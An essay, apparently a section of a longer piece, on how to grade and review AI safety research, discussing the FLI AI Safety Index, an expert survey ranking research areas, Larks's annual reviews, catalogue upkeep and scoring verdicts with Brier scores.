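The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts evidence and grades in one document. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. At the start of December 2026, it still listed the July edition as its latest.

The index grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, so it isn't a review of research. Only two of its 37 indicators directly concern safety research, one covering the company's own technical work and the other its support for work by others, so a company could publish excellent interpretability papers and still get a poor grade.

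The institute's staff gather evidence on each company from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven named experts, all volunteers, read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know about. The institute averages the grades within each of six domains, then averages the domains. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. The grading sheets fill about 85 pages, so a reader who doubts a grade can look up what the reviewers saw.

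The Future of Life Institute names the reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential. This probably makes it easier to be harsh, which is useful in a field where few people will sign a low grade. But readers can't tell whether an average of 2.0 came from five Cs or from two As, two Fs and a C. They also can't discount a particular reviewer's opinion. For example, Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator covers how companies engage with such regulation, but readers can't see her grades.

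Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute acknowledges that this freedom can make grading less consistent, and that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

Small differences in the scores mean very little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a C+ instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 / 4 / 6, or about 0.0125, which could have changed the order. The report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C in the table and a C+ in the text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so the table looks right. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so someone who read only the text would not learn that its grade had fallen.

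The format would suit research agendas. An organiser could prepare a few pages of evidence on each of ten agendas, ask seven named people to grade them, and publish all seven grades for each agenda without saying who gave which. Readers would see the disagreement, and the graders would keep most of their protection. The organiser should choose the graders carefully, since the same people tend to appear on many panels. Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj, two of the index's seven reviewers, are also on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

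### Ranking research areas by survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked a larger group to judge research itself. It invited 515 researchers to take its *Expert Survey* between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 rated at least one research area. Of those who described themselves, about half were academics, and only one gave a government as their main affiliation.

Respondents marked their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The one on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. These six areas had the highest products of the two averages:

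| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
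| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have come sixth. A grantmaker should probably put more trust in the area that actually came sixth, because 16 people rated it. Another 29 areas had too few raters to rank. The organisers also published a list of the 15 most promising areas. It was supposed to include only areas averaging at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of them scored below 4 for tractability.

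The choice of raters creates a conflict of interest. The organisers started by inviting people who had written key papers in each area, and asked respondents to rate the areas they knew best, so many were probably judging whether their own subject deserved another $10 million. The ranking still holds if everyone is equally generous to their own area, but nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous. The conflict may partly explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

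The best feature of the design is that it scores importance and tractability separately. Controlling who can access AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A small funder would do well to avoid this work, while a government could reasonably treat the same scores as a reason to spend much more than $10 million on it. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly found that the most cost-effective priorities were shared tools and procedures, while the most important ones tended to need action by governments or large institutions.

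### Keeping a review going

Larks stopped writing the reviews after the 2021 edition. He later wrote that they had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that he had never known how many people they helped. He learned little from votes on the forum, because posts that took far less effort also did well. In the last edition he had asked readers to tell him if the review had influenced their donations. Some donors did, occasionally years later, but they generally didn't say how much money was involved. The highlight was hearing, long afterwards, that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the review. Someone from Manifund offered to pay Larks for past editions and to commission reviews for 2022 and 2023, but the series did not resume.

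Larks may also have been describing research for one audience and grading it for another. A reader of the first edition, *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, pointed out that it was useful to people who just wanted an overview of the research. By 2021, Larks was spending more of his time collecting information and less analysing it, and he advertised for an assistant. A grader who starts from somebody else's catalogue can skip much of the collecting. No good catalogue existed for most of the years Larks was writing, but one does now, so a new graded review should take less work than his.

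Catalogues have their own upkeep problems. The Shallow Review's team spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, which is too little to read most of the papers. In 2024, a commenter complained that the review listed a comment by Nate Soares of MIRI as a critique of one agenda, although Soares had described it as an attempt to restate the plan. The commenter had copied the complaint from his own response to the 2023 edition. Compilers who start from last year's list will carry over its mistakes unless they check the old comments first.

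The invented titles in AE Studio's 2025 entry were a worse error, because they could have sent a reader looking for papers that don't exist. The address of the invented critique contained the words "example-critique", which suggests that a language model had filled in a template and nobody had clicked on the link. The compilers had promised to edit in corrections, but it isn't clear whether they fixed this entry. A dated note beside it would have made this clear. They could also catch most errors of this kind with a program that compares each listed title with the title of the linked page, which would take minutes for 800 links.

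A reader of the 2024 edition suggested letting researchers propose changes to their own entries in a public repository. Corrections would arrive faster, but someone would have to check them, because a researcher with permission to edit her own entry could also delete the critiques in it. If the repository fell out of date, other reviews that relied on it would have gaps. The Future of Life Institute, for example, took part of its evidence on companies' research from AI Lab Watch, a tracker last updated in September 2025, and had to add the later work itself.

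### Making a verdict checkable

Nobody can be shown to be wrong about "echo auditing has stalled". Its defenders can always point to a new paper, and its critics can always call that paper minor. A reviewer can make the verdict checkable by saying what would count as failure, by when, and how likely she thinks it is:

> There is an 80% probability that, by 31 December 2028, no independent test will have shown echo auditing catching at least half of planted lies in any of the three strongest public models.

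She should also name the person who will decide, because people will argue about what "independent" means.

A simple way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. The five members of the invented committee gave probabilities of failure from 35% to 95%, and would score as follows:

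| Forecast of failure | Score if the method fails | Score if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

The Brier score rewards people for giving the probability they really believe. If the true chance of failure is p and a reviewer says q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reviewer can't change the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it is the same for exaggerating and softening by the same amount. If p is 80%, an honest reviewer expects to score 0.16. A reviewer who believes 80% but writes 60% to avoid a quarrel expects 0.20, and one who writes 95% to get attention expects about 0.18.

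One verdict is far too little evidence to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose two reviewers each judge ten agendas that all have an 80% chance of failing, and one says 80% every time while the other says 60%. The worse forecaster will still do at least as well about a third of the time. It would take roughly 60 independent verdicts to distinguish them with reasonable confidence, and verdicts about similar methods aren't independent. A reviewer who scored ten agendas a year would need at least six years, which is how long Larks kept reviewing.

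Some annual reviews already do part of this. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) writes that he makes predictions each year and later grades them. The three past predictions he mentions when introducing the report all came true, including one that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, but readers need the complete list, including the misses, to judge a forecaster. In *AI in 2025*, Leech praises someone for registering predictions, because the predictions reminded people what unusually fast progress would have looked like in concrete terms.

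### Three of Larks's judgments in hindsight

Larks didn't attach probabilities or deadlines to most of his judgments, so nobody can give him a Brier score. Readers can still learn from what happened next.

In 2018, Larks argued that governments would enact no useful AI policy without a consensus among experts such as top machine learning researchers, and that pushing directly for policy would probably make that consensus harder to reach. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute could list laws in California, New York and Illinois that were in force or about to be, alongside the European Union's code of practice. Experts still disagreed about the size of the risks, so a critic could say that Larks was wrong. A defender could reply that many leading researchers had publicly warned about AI by then and that this amounted to a consensus, or that the laws aren't useful. Larks had defined neither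 "useful" nor "consensus". Scoring him would also require guessing his probability. If he was wrong, his Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.90 for a 95% forecast and 0.49 for a 70% one.

Larks's 2018 decision to stop giving to MIRI looks better. In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the private research it had started in 2017, and its leaders began looking for more promising directions. A donor who followed Larks avoided funding work that MIRI itself found disappointing. But Larks hadn't predicted that the research would fail. He had said he couldn't tell, and he would have been equally right to say so if it had succeeded. His decision deserves credit mostly for its reasoning and only a little for its outcome.

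Larks thought highly of the Future of Humanity Institute's research and expected the Centre for the Governance of AI, which split off from it in 2021, to keep doing good work. Oxford University closed the institute in April 2024, and the Centre was still publishing in August 2026. These outcomes are weak evidence of the quality of the research, so they do little to test Larks's verdicts. The institute's closing statement described administrative difficulties with its faculty, and an organisation can survive for years on mediocre work.

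These are three judgments out of hundreds, and a different three could make Larks look much better or much worse. That is a good reason to decide in advance which verdicts to score.

Even a well-written verdict can be hard to score if people act on it. If an influential reviewer gives echo auditing an 80% chance of failing, funders may leave, and the method may then fail for lack of money. The reviewer would score well for a prediction she helped bring true. The tractability ratings in the *Expert Survey* are also hard to score, because they predict what an extra $10 million would achieve, and for most areas nobody may ever spend that money.

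A reviewer can deal with both problems by giving two probabilities, such as 60% if the two groups raise at least $1 million between them by the end of 2027 and 90% if they don't. Only one of these will ever be scored, but the gap between them immediately shows a donor how much difference the reviewer thinks the money would make.
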